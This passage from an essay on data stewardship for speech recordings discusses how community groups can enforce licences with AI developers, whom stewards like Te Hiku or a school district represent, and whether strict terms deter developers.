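A contract offers little protection if nobody can afford to enforce it. In the earlier bargaining example, the community group received $35,000 for its recordings, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost more than that. The group would also struggle to prove a financial loss, because a speaker whose recording is used in a forbidden product may be angry but not have lost any money.

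The fixed payment in the sample agreement is meant to help with this, because the district wouldn't have to calculate its loss for each late week. American courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if it looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the parties can't simply choose a figure large enough to frighten the company. Cheap arbitration might help too, as long as the contributors can still publish the dispute and its outcome.

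Small groups do better with terms that take effect without a court. They can ask for payment before delivery, keep the test recordings themselves, and publish the agreement so that journalists and regulators can see when the company misses a deadline. These terms make bad behaviour more visible and require very little of the group, though they don't force a large company to behave well.

### Who does the steward answer to?

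A steward may also fail to represent the people whose data it holds. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, so its owners are identifiable communities, but many people who speak te reo Māori belong to other iwi. Speakers of African American English never chose Howard to decide which companies may learn from their dialect. Howard has expertise and standing, but it's a research university, and it might put researchers' access to the data ahead of what a speaker in rural Georgia would want, such as a phone that understands them.

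The same problem arises under NOODL. Its creators hope communities will decide what benefit to ask for, but Tarkowski notes that the licence can't enforce their participation. A dataset provider could choose a benefit that mostly helps itself, such as free computing for its own laboratory.

Contributors could elect a small panel with a veto over new kinds of use, and the steward could publish every licence it grants. Contributors should also be free to give copies of their recordings to someone else if they lose confidence in the steward. A school district has an advantage as steward because voters elect its board and can remove it. But the board answers to all voters, and parents of children who ride the buses might want stricter terms with Waymo than voters who use its taxis.

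### Will strict terms drive developers away?

Strict terms will drive some developers away if they can buy similar recordings elsewhere, as the company in the bargaining example could. A steward's licence also doesn't cover recordings of the same language from other sources. Te Hiku's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the organisation's evaluation of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech model, which the organisation presents as a case study in colonisation.

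Paperwork can put off well-intentioned developers too. A start-up building a dictation app for people with dysarthria may not have the staff that Google has to negotiate a separate benefit with each community. Standard contracts would reduce that work, and a steward could offer small companies lighter terms, as NOODL does for poorer countries.

Some terms burden an honest developer much more than others. Restricted operation and large payments can be expensive. An independent test costs something to run, but a developer that expects its repair to work has little to fear from the result. Letting contributors speak freely is almost no burden unless they have something damaging to say. A group in a weak position could therefore concede on money but insist on the test and the right to publish. It should be suspicious of a developer that would rather pay more than accept either.
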